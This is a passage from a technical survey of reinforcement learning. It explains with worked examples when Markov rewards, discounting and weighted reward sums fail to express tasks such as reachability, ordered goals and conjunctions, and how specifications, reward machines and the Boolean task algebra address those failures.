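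Even with absorbing states, a limit on risk can make a fixed rule for each state inadequate. In one version of Omidi and colleagues' example, each attempt reaches the goal with probability 8%, causes a disaster with probability 2%, and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that makes attempts with any fixed positive probability per step will eventually reach the goal with probability 80% and have a disaster with probability 20%. If the designer allows at most a 16% chance of disaster, the only acceptable fixed rule is never to try. An agent could instead choose at random once at the start, with an 80% chance of trying until something happens and a 20% chance of never trying. It would then reach the goal with probability 64% and have a disaster with probability exactly 16%. To do this, it has to remember its choice or follow an equivalent rule that changes with time. It needs memory because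 of the risk limit, since the state already shows the order of events.

### The wet robot

The drying rule in the 2018 gridworld is harder to express than the carpet rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues state that a Markov reward cannot express it directly, but they do not prove it. Four trajectories are enough to do so. Suppose a plain tile has a blue, a brown and a yellow neighbour. The robot starts on the plain tile and visits each neighbour once, returning to the plain tile after each visit.

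| Order of visits | Drying rule |
|---|---|
| blue, brown, yellow | passes |
| brown, blue, yellow | fails |
| brown, yellow, blue | passes |
| blue, yellow, brown | fails |

Let *b* be the value of a visit to the blue tile, including the way back, and *d* the value of a visit to the brown drying tile. Each visit takes two steps, so the discount from one visit to the next is γ², written *g* below. In the first two rows, yellow comes last and contributes equally to both returns. For the first row to rank above the second,

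*b* + *gd* > *d* + *gb*, which means that *b* > *d*.

In the last two rows, yellow comes second in both. For the third row to rank above the fourth,

*d* + *g*²*b* > *b* + *g*²*d*, which means that *d* > *b*.

These requirements contradict each other for every discount factor below 1, and without discounting all four trajectories have the same return, so lowering γ doesn't help as it did with the carpet. Discounting can favour visiting the water early or visiting the drying tile early, but the correct order depends on when the robot recharges.

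To judge a trajectory correctly, an observer needs the two bits that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues mention. Both start at 0 and change as follows.

| The robot steps on | "Wet now" | "Has recharged while wet" |
|---|---|---|
| blue | becomes 1 | stays the same |
| brown | becomes 0 | stays the same |
| yellow | stays the same | becomes 1 if "wet now" is 1 |
| any other tile | stays the same | stays the same |

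The trajectory satisfies the drying rule if the second bit is still 0 at the end. The two bits have four combinations, but wetness no longer matters after a violation, so only three situations need to be distinguished: dry with no violation, wet with no violation, and already in violation. If the trial ended at the first charger, the second bit would be unnecessary, because the robot's wetness on arrival would determine the result.

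The state leaves out whether the robot is wet now, but a moisture sensor could supply this because it is part of the robot's present condition. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues include "is wet" among the features they give to a reward learner in their lava experiment. Whether the robot has recharged while wet is a fact about the past. Unless charging wet leaves visible damage, no sensor can detect it later, so something has to record it when it happens.

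## Whether a goal is reached and how soon

"Win the race" is a pass-or-fail task that depends on whether the runner crosses the line before the rival, while "run as fast as possible" is a matter of degree. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that a specification cannot encode the second task. A specification needs a cutoff such as "finish within 12 steps", which gives the value 1 both to a runner who takes 4 steps and to one who takes 12. By contrast, a numerical reward of −1 for every step before the finish ranks each faster run above each slower one.

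A Markov reward can express winning if the state records whether the rival has finished. The reward is 1 for crossing the line while the rival is still running, and 0 for every other step. (If the rival's chance of finishing depends on the rival's position, the state needs that too, or the transitions will not be Markovian.)

If the state records only the runner's position, it doesn't show whether the rival has already finished when the runner steps onto the line. That step should earn 1 if the rival hasn't finished and 0 otherwise, but a Markov reward must give it the same number in both cases. The missing information also affects how the runner should run. Suppose the rival always finishes at step 30, and sprinting down the final straight risks a fall. The runner should jog after reaching the straight at step 15, but sprint after reaching it at step 25. The result that Ding describes implies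 that no Markov reward on positions alone gives a runner any advantage for counting steps.

As with the petrol station, the state lacks memory that the task needs, and adding the rival to the state fixes this. A second difficulty remains even when the state contains everything relevant, because the return usually discounts later rewards.

### Discounting as a preference for speed

Suppose reaching a goal earns 1, once, and everything else earns 0. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, point out that a trajectory which first reaches the goal at step k is then worth γᵏ. (Leaving the first reward undiscounted would make it γᵏ⁻¹, which scales every value equally and changes no ranking.)

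A robot might have two routes to a goal. The first takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The second takes 5 steps and succeeds 80% of the time, but otherwise the robot gets stuck for good.

| Discount factor | Sure route: γ²⁰ | Risky route: 0.8 × γ⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.122 | 0.472 |
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.761 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 | 0.8 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the risky route is worth almost four times as much as the sure one, but at 0.99 the sure route is worth more. The two are worth the same when γ¹⁵ = 0.8, which gives a γ of about 0.985.

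A larger reward for the goal does not change which route has the higher value, because it multiplies both values equally. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 3 for getting stuck does give the sure route the higher value. But in an environment where the only route succeeds 70% of the time, the same penalty makes trying it worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 before discounting, so the robot does best by staying where it is and never reaches the goal.

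Discounting distorts the value more when the goal is farther away. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discounted value as a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal safely, and notes that the bound becomes very loose when the goal is far away, even if the robot is very likely to get there. The paper divides out the effect of discounting to get a more useful estimate, but that estimate is no longer a guaranteed bound.

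Sometimes the preference for speed is welcome. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, wanted language models to reach correct answers with less intermediate reasoning. They treated each reasoning token (a word or piece of a word) as a step, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Without discounting, the expected return is simply the model's accuracy. With γ close to 1, it is approximately

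p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)],

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of a successful attempt. As γ approaches 1, the bracket approaches 1 as well, so differences in p decide between policies and L only breaks ties. A γ that is too low can favour a shorter policy that succeeds less often, as in the two-route example. In their experiments on mathematics problems, discounting shortened the models' reasoning substantially while accuracy matched that of undiscounted training.

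### One reward for every environment

A designer who knows the two routes can choose γ or the penalty to suit them. A learning agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities, so a reward that works for any of them would be better. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no discounted reward does this for the task "eventually reach the goal". In its four-state example, for every reward and discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which a policy can be optimal for the reward without being the most likely to reach the goal.

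The proof can be illustrated with two doors. The left door leads directly to the goal, while the right one leads to a waiting room with a lift that may take the agent to the goal.

1. Suppose first that the left door always works and the lift never comes. The left door is the correct choice, so an adequate reward must give it a higher return, by some margin.
2. Because of discounting, everything that happens after a certain step t adds up to no more than half of that margin.
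3. Now change the probabilities. The lift is certain to come eventually, but it almost never comes in the first t steps. The left door very occasionally leads to a dead end. The right door has become the correct choice, because it leads to the goal with probability 1.
4. For the first t steps, though, the waiting room is almost always just as it was when the lift never came. The later steps count for too little to make up the margin, so the left door still has the higher return.

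Suppose the left door works 90% of the time and the lift comes with probability 0.1% at each step. If reaching the goal earns 1 and γ is 0.99, the left door is worth about 0.89 and the right door about 0.09. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the right door's value to 0.91, just above the left door's 0.90. If γ stays at 0.9999 but the lift comes only once in 100,000 steps on average, the right door's value falls back to 0.09.

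Alur and colleagues note that the proof covers rewards that depend on the entire history, and that a similar proof works for safety tasks of the form "never do X". Giving the reward memory therefore can't solve the problem, which comes from the way the return adds up rewards over time. In the terms of the 2018 argument, this is a problem with "quantitative" rewards, and it would remain even if they were not "Markovian".

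The theorem concerns a single reward that must work under all transition probabilities. Rewards are much less limited when they only have to work in one known environment. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) shows that every finite environment with a given reward has a "Blackwell discount factor" below 1. For any discount factor above this threshold, every policy that maximises the discounted return also maximises the long-run average reward. Omidi and colleagues showed that if the goal is absorbing and earns 1 per step, the policies that maximise the average reward are the ones most likely to reach it.

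Such a threshold exists because there are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and the difference between two policies' values is a ratio of polynomials in γ. Unless this difference is zero everywhere, it changes sign only finitely often, so the ranking is fixed for every γ above the last change. In the two-route example, the last change is at γ = 0.985. Grand-Clément and Petrik also give a formula for a γ guaranteed to be high enough, but it depends on the transition probabilities, so an agent that has yet to learn them cannot use it.

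A deadline also removes the problem. The specifications of the 2018 paper apply to trajectories of a fixed length τ. If the state records the time and whatever else the specification depends on, the reward can be given only at step τ, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Discounting reduces the reward for every success by the same factor, so the expected return is proportional to the probability of success. The theorem about reaching a goal applies to "eventually", which has no deadline.

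### Averages in place of discounts

Without a deadline, the agent can instead be judged by its long-run average reward. Alur and colleagues show that this works for reaching a goal and for safety, under any transition probabilities. For reaching a goal, they use a two-state reward machine that gives 0 per step until the first visit to the goal and 1 per step from then on. The expected average then equals the probability of reaching the goal, even if the agent can leave it again. In the example, the sure route scores 1 and the risky one 0.8, regardless of their lengths. For safety, the machine gives 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards.

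Maximizing average reward can favor the wrong policy for some tasks that never end. Suppose a guard robot must visit a post infinitely often, however long the gaps between visits, and receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. One policy guarantees a visit every 100 steps, so it always completes the task, with an average reward of 0.01. Another has a 90% chance of keeping the robot at the post permanently and a 10% chance of locking it out forever. Its expected average reward is 0.9, although it fails the task one time in ten.

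The machine could instead keep giving 1 per step for 100 steps after each visit. The first option would then have a perfect average, but in a larger building, where visits are 10,000 steps apart, the average would again be about 0.01. Alur and colleagues prove that every such finite machine has the same weakness. If the robot stays away from the post long enough, the machine must start repeating its states. The average reward over that cycle has to be lower than the average for standing at the post, or a robot that never returns would earn at least as much as one that stays there. Long enough gaps between visits therefore bring the overall average down towards the lower figure.

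The theorem covers only reward machines whose only inputs are propositions, such as "at the post", and which are fixed before anyone knows which environment they will be used in. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could do better. Le and colleagues showed that it could in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. They proved that every task in temporal logic, and in a somewhat larger class called ω-regular, has a reward machine for which the policies with the highest average reward are also the most likely to complete the task. The machine depends on the states and actions but not on the transition probabilities.

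Their construction rewards the guard robot for keeping to a suitable round, whatever the frequency of its visits. It works as follows when the designer knows which transitions are possible:

1. Combine the environment with an automaton that tracks progress on the task.
2. Find sets of combined states in which the agent can stay for ever and complete the task by doing so. In each set, fix one action per state, so that the agent keeps visiting every state in the set.
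3. Give 1 per step while the agent follows the fixed actions in such a set. If it deviates, give 0 from then on.

A round that passes the post every 10,000 steps now has the same average as one that passes it every 10 steps. If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine records each transition as it occurs and revises the sets. Discovering a new transition can then restore the reward after a deviation. A machine that records every combination of transitions may need exponentially many states. When the designer knows the possible transitions, Le and colleagues can make the machine about as small as the automaton for the task.

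Numerical rewards can therefore express all these tasks if they depend on history and the agent maximises average reward. But the designer still has to start with a specification, and the machine's rewards come from working out which behaviour satisfies it.

### What an agent can learn in finite time

A reward or specification may express a task exactly and still be hard to learn from. The usual standard for learnability is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The designer chooses a tolerance and an acceptable probability of failure, δ. The algorithm must then produce a policy within that tolerance of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of trials that does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

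*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a task written in temporal logic meets this standard if and only if the agent's success or failure is always determined within some fixed number of steps. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" meets it, as do the fixed-length specifications of the 2018 paper, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the trap" do not.

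An environment with two buttons shows why. Each press of one button takes the agent to the goal with a small probability p, each press of the other takes it to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which button is which and can only guess until it reaches the goal or the trap. If it always presses the same button, it will eventually reach the one that button leads to with probability 1.

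Yang and colleagues show that the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) trials. With δ at 10%, that is about 160 trials if p is 1%, about 1,600 if p is 0.1%, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of trials is always enough. In their experiments with existing algorithms on this environment, the number of trials needed also rose steeply as p fell.

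This result does not apply to discounted rewards. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is PAC-learnable if a long enough beginning of a trajectory always determines the objective's value to within any chosen tolerance. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the first 44 steps determine the return to within 0.1. The proof also covers discounted reward machines, so the guarantee can hold even when rewards depend on memory.

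But the guarantee concerns the discounted return, which may not be what the designer cares about. In the two-button environment with p at one in a million and γ at 0.9, always pressing the right button has a value of about 0.000009, and always pressing the wrong one has a value of 0. This difference is well within any ordinary tolerance, so an agent can meet the guarantee by always pressing the wrong button, even though it is then certain to end up in the trap. Averaging rewards instead of discounting them avoids this distortion, but no PAC algorithm exists for average rewards in general either.

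An algorithm can still find the right answer in the long run without a guarantee after finitely many trials. Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems with discount factors γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, while reducing the tolerance and the probability of failure. Eventually γ exceeds the Blackwell discount factor, whose value need not be known in advance.

Palasamudram and colleagues reach a similar result for "eventually reach the goal" without using rewards. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ. It simulates the environment, estimates the transition probabilities and computes a policy directly from the estimated chance of reaching the goal. The permitted error and probability of failure are also 1/2ᵏ. The proof has three parts:

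- The assumption about the smallest probability eventually becomes true. From then on, known results provide enough simulations to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability.
- There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a gap between the best and the next best. Once the permitted error is below the gap, a nearly optimal policy must be exactly optimal.
- The failure probabilities 1/2ᵏ add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

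After some stage, therefore, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. The earlier theorem already established that the policies are exactly optimal in all but finitely many rounds, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as showing only that the policies' values converge, and present their own result as stronger. Their work adds an implementation and an account, in terms of the environment itself, of when the policies become optimal. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies stopped improving at a median of stage 2. The algorithm's bounds take longer to confirm that a policy is good. On one benchmark, they began to approach the true value only around stage 16.

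Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, estimate the chance of reaching the goal directly, without estimating the transition probabilities. They keep one estimate for each state-action pair, fixed at 1 in goal states and 0 in states where the attempt has failed. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the highest estimate available in the next state. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, this requires 4,000 estimates, against up to 4 million transition probabilities for a full model. Convergence requires that every attempt eventually succeeds or fails. The proof then uses the expected time until the attempt ends in place of the discount factor used for ordinary Q-learning.

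Chang and Bansal say their method avoids a reduction to rewards, but they also call reachability the γ = 1 case of the ordinary scheme. An undiscounted Markov reward of 1 for reaching the goal gives exactly the same estimates. A per-state reward is therefore adequate for this task, and the discount caused the problem.

### When a task that ignores speed produces it

Discounting can make an agent hurry even when its task doesn't require speed. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that the environment can do this too. Although a specification can't express "run as fast as possible", they argue that an agent whose only task is to win a race will run as fast as it can if every step carries some risk of losing.

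If that risk is q per step, a runner who needs k steps wins with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. When q is 0.05, the probability of winning is 0.60 for a runner who needs 10 steps and 0.36 for one who needs 20. This probability equals the discounted value γᵏ with γ = 1 − q, which fits the interpretation of the discount as a chance of "death" at every step.

Running as fast as possible is best only if the extra speed does not itself make losing more likely. If the 10-step runner also has a 6% chance of falling at each step, the chance of winning is (0.95 × 0.94)¹⁰, or about 0.32. Jogging for 20 steps is then better, with a chance of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Running faster also helps only if the rival could win at any step. Without the risk of falling, runs of 10 and 20 steps win equally often against a rival who always finishes at step 30.

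*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) reports the effect in real drones. Drones trained to win races against opponents learned to fly near their physical limits, to overtake and to block. They outperformed drones trained alone on a reward for progress along the course, especially when there were obstacles. Such training normally discounts rewards as well, so the opponents may not have been the only reason the drones flew fast.

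If q is 0, the probability of winning is 1 for any number of steps, so an agent with the specification "win" has no reason to hurry, while an agent with a discounted reward still does. This difference matters when someone tries to infer a task from watching races, because the runners may be hurrying because of the task or because of the risk of losing. A designer who wants an early finish when there is no risk of losing must specify it with a deadline, a cost per step or a discount.

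## Combining tasks: why adding rewards is not "and"

Most tasks consist of several smaller ones. The robot in the 2018 gridworld has to recharge without touching lava and obey the drying rule. A designer who has already stated each task separately would like to combine them without starting again. The difficulty of doing so depends on whether the tasks are stated as specifications or as rewards.

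### Exact rules for specifications

Let *a* be 1 if a trajectory passes specification A and 0 if it fails, and define *b* the same way for B. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give three rules for combining them.

| Combination | Value | The trajectory passes if |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | min(*a*, *b*) | it passes A and passes B |
| either A or B | max(*a*, *b*) | it passes at least one of them |
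| B if A | max(1 − *a*, *b*) | it fails A or passes B |

They describe the last rule as task A triggering task B. The rule ignores timing, although "triggering" suggests that A comes first. If A is "handle raw chicken" and B is "wash your hands", a cook who washes first and then handles the chicken satisfies the rule. To require washing afterwards, the designer has to put a temporal operator inside the condition, as the drying rule does with "since".

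"One after the other" has no rule of this kind, because *a* and *b* don't contain enough information. A robot that visits the kitchen and then the office passes both "visit the kitchen" and "visit the office", and so does a robot that visits them in the opposite order. The combined specification has to check whether the trajectory can be cut in two so that the first part passes A and the second passes B.

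None of these rules contains a weight or a discount factor, and they are the same in every environment.

### A weighted sum is not "and"

The usual way to combine two rewards is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. This often works. Suppose the robot earns 1 for achieving A and 1 for achieving B, the weights *w*A and *w*B are positive, and there is no discounting. Achieving both earns *w*A + *w*B, which is more than achieving either alone, so a policy that is certain to achieve both, if one exists, maximises the weighted sum.

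The sum can go wrong when success is uncertain. Suppose the robot has three options:

- Option 1 achieves A and B together with probability 0.4, and otherwise achieves neither.
- Option 2 is certain to achieve A but never achieves B.
- Option 3 is certain to achieve B but never achieves A.

If the task is "both", option 1 is the only one with any chance of success. Its expected reward is 0.4(*w*A + *w*B), while the other two options earn *w*A and *w*B. For option 1 to be the best choice, we need

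0.4(*w*A + *w*B) > *w*A and 0.4(*w*A + *w*B) > *w*B.

Adding these inequalities gives 0.8(*w*A + *w*B) > *w*A + *w*B, which is impossible for positive weights. Setting both weights to −1 ranks option 1 first, with −0.8 against −1 for each of the others, but only because option 1 achieves less on average. A robot with those weights would do best by doing nothing.

If option 1 worked 60% of the time, it would score highest under equal weights. But the required success rate can rise with the number of sub-tasks. Suppose a job has ten sub-tasks, and for each one there is an option that always achieves the other nine but never that one. By the same addition, no positive weights will make a policy that achieves either all ten or none score highest unless it succeeds more than 90% of the time.

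The designer sometimes does want a sum. Someone who would like the dishes washed and the floor swept may well prefer being sure of one to a 40% chance of both. But a letter needs both a stamp and an address, since either is useless without the other.

The proof rules out only weighted sums, not every numerical reward. If the final state has one flag for A and another for B, the designer can give 1 for a final state with both flags set and 0 for any other. The three options then have the correct values of 0.4, 0 and 0. The new reward is still Markov, but it isn't a weighted sum of the rewards for A and B, and its expected value can't be calculated from theirs. For example, a fourth option that achieves A alone with probability 0.4 and B alone with probability 0.4 has the same expected rewards for A and B as option 1, but it never achieves both.

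Taking the smaller of the two rewards at each step can't replace the flags if the rewards arrive at different times. If a robot earns 1 for watering the plants at step 3 and 1 for feeding the cat at step 8, the smaller reward is 0 at every step. The minimum rule for specifications avoids this problem because it compares results for the whole trajectory.

### When several rewards reduce to one

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about combining rewards. They consider a rule that ranks all policies using only their expected returns J₁, …, J_k under *k* Markov rewards. If any single Markov reward produces the same ranking in that environment, then some weighted sum of the *k* rewards, possibly with zero or negative weights, produces it too (Theorem 1). So if no weighted sum can reproduce the rule's ranking, no Markov reward on those states can.

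The proof again represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected discounted visits, so the policy's value under any reward is a weighted sum of those coordinates.

1. Suppose a single reward R reproduces the ranking. Two policies with the same J₁, …, J_k are tied in the ranking, so they must have the same value under R.
2. The policies' points fill a region without gaps. It follows that if a change of direction in this region leaves all the old values unchanged, it leaves the value under R unchanged as well.
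3. By linear algebra, the value under R must then be a weighted sum of the old values.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules that a designer might reasonably want. There are exceptions for each rule, but only in cases where the rule becomes trivial.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| strict priority | by J₁, then by J₂ if J₁ is tied, and so on | all rewards that distinguish between policies rank them identically or in exactly opposite orders |
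| worst case | by the lowest of J₁, …, J_k | the same reward gives the lowest value for every policy |
| thresholds | by how many of the values reach their thresholds | there is no threshold that some policies reach and others miss |
| constraint | by J₁ up to a threshold, and by J₂ above it | the two rewards rank policies identically, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy reaches it |

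In a known environment, giving the first reward a large enough weight produces the same best policy as strict priority. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so their J₁ values have a smallest nonzero gap, and a large enough weight makes that gap outweigh any difference in J₂. However, the theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, including those that act at random. Two of these can differ in J₁ by an arbitrarily small amount, so no fixed weight guarantees strict priority across the whole ranking. The necessary weight also depends on the transition probabilities.

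The theorem resembles a result in economics that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that whenever two lotteries give every member of a group the same expected utility, they also give the group the same expected utility. He showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In reinforcement learning, the rewards correspond to the members' utilities, and the trajectories to the lottery outcomes. Skalse and Abate still needed a new proof, because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and allowed every possible lottery over them. An environment can have infinitely many trajectories, and policies can produce only some of the distributions over them.

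Theorem 1 doesn't apply when options are ranked by the chance of achieving both tasks, because the separate values don't determine that chance. The fourth option above has the same separate values as option 1 but a different chance of achieving both. This is why the reward based on two flags can exist.

Specifications don't solve every problem in the table either. Suppose a robot can achieve either A or B but not both, and the designer wants to maximise the lower of the two success probabilities. Tossing a coin is best, since it gives each task a probability of 0.5. But under any score for whole trajectories, including a specification, the coin toss's expected score is the average of the scores for always choosing A and always choosing B, so it can't rank above both.

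### Combining solved tasks

Several researchers have tried to combine the solutions to tasks an agent has already learned, instead of combining the rewards and training again. They mostly work with Q-values. An action's Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards.

An early exact result comes from Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, published in 2009. It concerns problems with the same dynamics and the same running costs, which differ only in the cost of where the agent ends up. The controller also pays for pushing the system away from its natural motion. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the final costs of two solved problems, the optimal controller for the final cost

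*f* = −log(*w*₁ exp(−*f*₁) + *w*₂ exp(−*f*₂))

is a mixture of the two controllers, with proportions that depend on the current state. The result is exact because the exponential of minus the optimal remaining cost satisfies a linear equation, and solutions of a linear equation can be added.

This formula is a soft version of "either". Suppose the first problem assigns a cost of 0 to leaving by the left exit and 10 to leaving by any other, and the second does the same for the right exit. With both weights at one half, the combined cost is about 0.7 for the left or right exit and 10 for any other. Todorov mixed controllers for two targets in a simulated arm. The hand went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something knocked it off course.

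Van Niekerk, James and colleagues extended the result to reinforcement learning in *Will it Blend?* (2018). If the transitions are deterministic and the tasks' rewards differ only in the final states, the Q-value for "either task" is the larger of the two tasks' Q-values.

For robots, "both" is often more useful. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) averages the Q-values of policies trained to earn reward while keeping their actions as random as possible. A policy trained this way to push a cylinder to a line on a table spreads its pushes along the whole line. Combining it with a policy for a second line produced a policy that pushed the cylinder to where the lines cross.

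They also trained a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it every time and stacked the blocks in 30% of attempts. The avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten attempts.

Haarnoja and colleagues prove a bound on how much the agent loses by averaging Q-values instead of training on the averaged reward. The bound grows with the divergence between the two policies, which measures how little their choices overlap. If one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.04. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for one policy and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, it is about 1.02. For deterministic policies that choose different actions, the divergence is infinite, so the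 bound puts no limit on the loss.

Even a perfect result would be optimal only for the average of the two rewards. In the example with three options, the average is 0.4 for option 1 and 0.5 for each of the others, so the robot would still favour the wrong options. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues similarly object that a policy can satisfy the bound and still break a safety constraint, such as staying out of lava.

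*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a correction that can remove the error from averaging Q-values, or from combining them in any other way, in entropy-regularized learning. But finding the correction means solving another reinforcement learning problem, so the agent has to learn again.

### The Boolean task algebra

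In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) obtain an exact "and" without further learning. They assume that transitions are deterministic, there is no discounting, and all tasks have the same rewards except in a shared set of final states, called goals. In the basic version, each task marks every goal as either wanted or unwanted. Combining two tasks with "and" keeps only the goals wanted in both, and the reward for each goal is the smaller of its rewards in the two tasks. For "or", they take the larger reward. They also add "not", which the earlier methods lacked.

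Taking the smaller of two ordinary Q-values would not be enough. Suppose a robot in a corridor may collect one object. A blue circle lies two steps to its left, a beige square two steps to its right, and a blue square six steps to its right. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and collecting an object that fits the task gives 2. The robot has learned two separate tasks, collecting something blue and collecting a square, and now it has to collect a blue square.

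For "blue", the Q-value is 1.8 for a step left and 1.6 for a step right, because after stepping right the robot would turn back. For "square", the values are reversed, so the smaller value is 1.6 in both directions. If the robot steps right, the smaller value becomes 1.7 for going back and 1.5 for going on, so it goes back. It will move back and forth around its starting point forever, because each Q-value reflects only the nearest blue object or the nearest square. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the smaller Q-value is never below the true value for "both". Here the true values are lower, at 1.4 for right and 1.2 for left.

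Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate Q-value for every goal, including unwanted ones. The agent receives a large penalty for finishing at a goal other than the one it is aiming for. If an unwanted object earns −0.1, the values for a step to the right are as follows.

| Aiming for | Task "blue" | Task "square" | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
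| beige square | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| blue square | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The largest number in the last column is 1.4, the true value of stepping right. The same calculation for stepping left gives 1.2, so the robot goes right and passes the beige square without collecting it. In their experiments, an agent that had learned two base tasks in a building with four rooms could immediately solve all 16 tasks that can be built from them with "and", "or" and "not".

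Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that the agent needs only two sets of Q-values to cover all tasks of the basic kind: one for a task in which every goal is acceptable and one for a task in which none is. This works because a goal that is acceptable in two tasks has the same value in both, as the blue square's row in the table shows. To combine tasks, the agent works out which goals are acceptable in the new task and looks up the matching values. The logical operations therefore apply only to sets of acceptable final states. Specifications combine in the same way, but as sets of whole trajectories.

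### Chance, safety and order

The algebra is no longer exact when transitions involve chance, and it fails in the example with three options. Neither paper works through this case. Let the final states be "both", "A only", "B only" and "neither". Each task gives a reward of 1 if it is completed and 0 if not, with a penalty of 10 if the robot finishes in a state other than the one it is aiming for. If the robot aims for "both", option 1 is worth 0.4 − 6 = −5.6. If it aims for "neither", option 1 is worth −4. Option 2 always finishes in "A only", which is worth 1 for task A and 0 for task B, so the smaller value is 0. The robot therefore chooses option 2 or option 3, although neither option can complete both tasks.

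In a deterministic environment, the best way to reach any of several goals is the best way to reach one of them. But when outcomes are random, the best action may be one that leads to either of two goals by chance, which no plan for a single goal would include. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct environments where every non-empty set of wanted goals has a different best action, so 16 goals require 65,535 actions.

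In practice the loss can be small. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that policies stayed optimal or very close to it when they relaxed their assumptions, including the one about chance. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made a robot slip up to 50% of the time in a building with 16 goals. Combined policies were nearly optimal when slips were rare, but fell further behind the optimum as they became more common. Their own method lost less performance than the original one.

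*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys methods that learn a general representation of an environment and use it to recover the Q-values for any reward they receive, rather than combining solved tasks. This saves training, but someone still has to supply a reward that represents completing both tasks.

The algebra also only concerns where a trajectory ends. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the algebra is designed for reaching goals by the shortest path, so "never touch lava on the way" needs an extension. Doing one task after another also needs an extension. According to *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), there is no known way to add up the values of successive sub-tasks and get the true value of the whole sequence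 in large problems with few rewards. It proposes storing predictions of where and when each sub-policy will finish, which can be chained together.

Combined values can still be a useful starting point for more learning. In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021), agents in two simulated worlds learned fastest when they started from the old tasks' Q-values, using the average for "and", the larger value for "or", and the first task's values for "then".

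Skill Machines, a 2024 extension of the algebra by Nangue Tasse and others, handle both safety constraints and the order of goals. As Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe them, they add flags to the state that record which constraints the agent has broken. A reward machine then tracks progress and selects the combination of goals to pursue at each stage. This lets an agent deliver coffee to an office and then collect the mail, without training for that particular sequence.

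## Adding memory to the state: how far the main reply goes

The counterexamples about order all depend on what the state leaves out. No Markov reward makes a single visit to the petrol station the only best choice, because the car's state records where it is but not where it has been. If the state also included the number of visits so far, a reward could depend on that number and still be Markov. If the state included the whole history, any reward that depends on the history would be Markov by definition. On this view, the limitation comes from the choice of state rather than from numerical rewards.

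### A reward for every history

Bowling and colleagues give this reply a precise form. They start from a person's preferences over finite histories and over lotteries between histories. They require the preferences to satisfy the four axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
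- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. If tea is better than coffee, a coin toss between tea and juice is better than a coin toss between coffee and juice.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

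Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function u represents them, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A reward then follows at once. If h is the history so far and h·t is the same history extended by the step t, the reward for that step is

u(h·t) − u(h).

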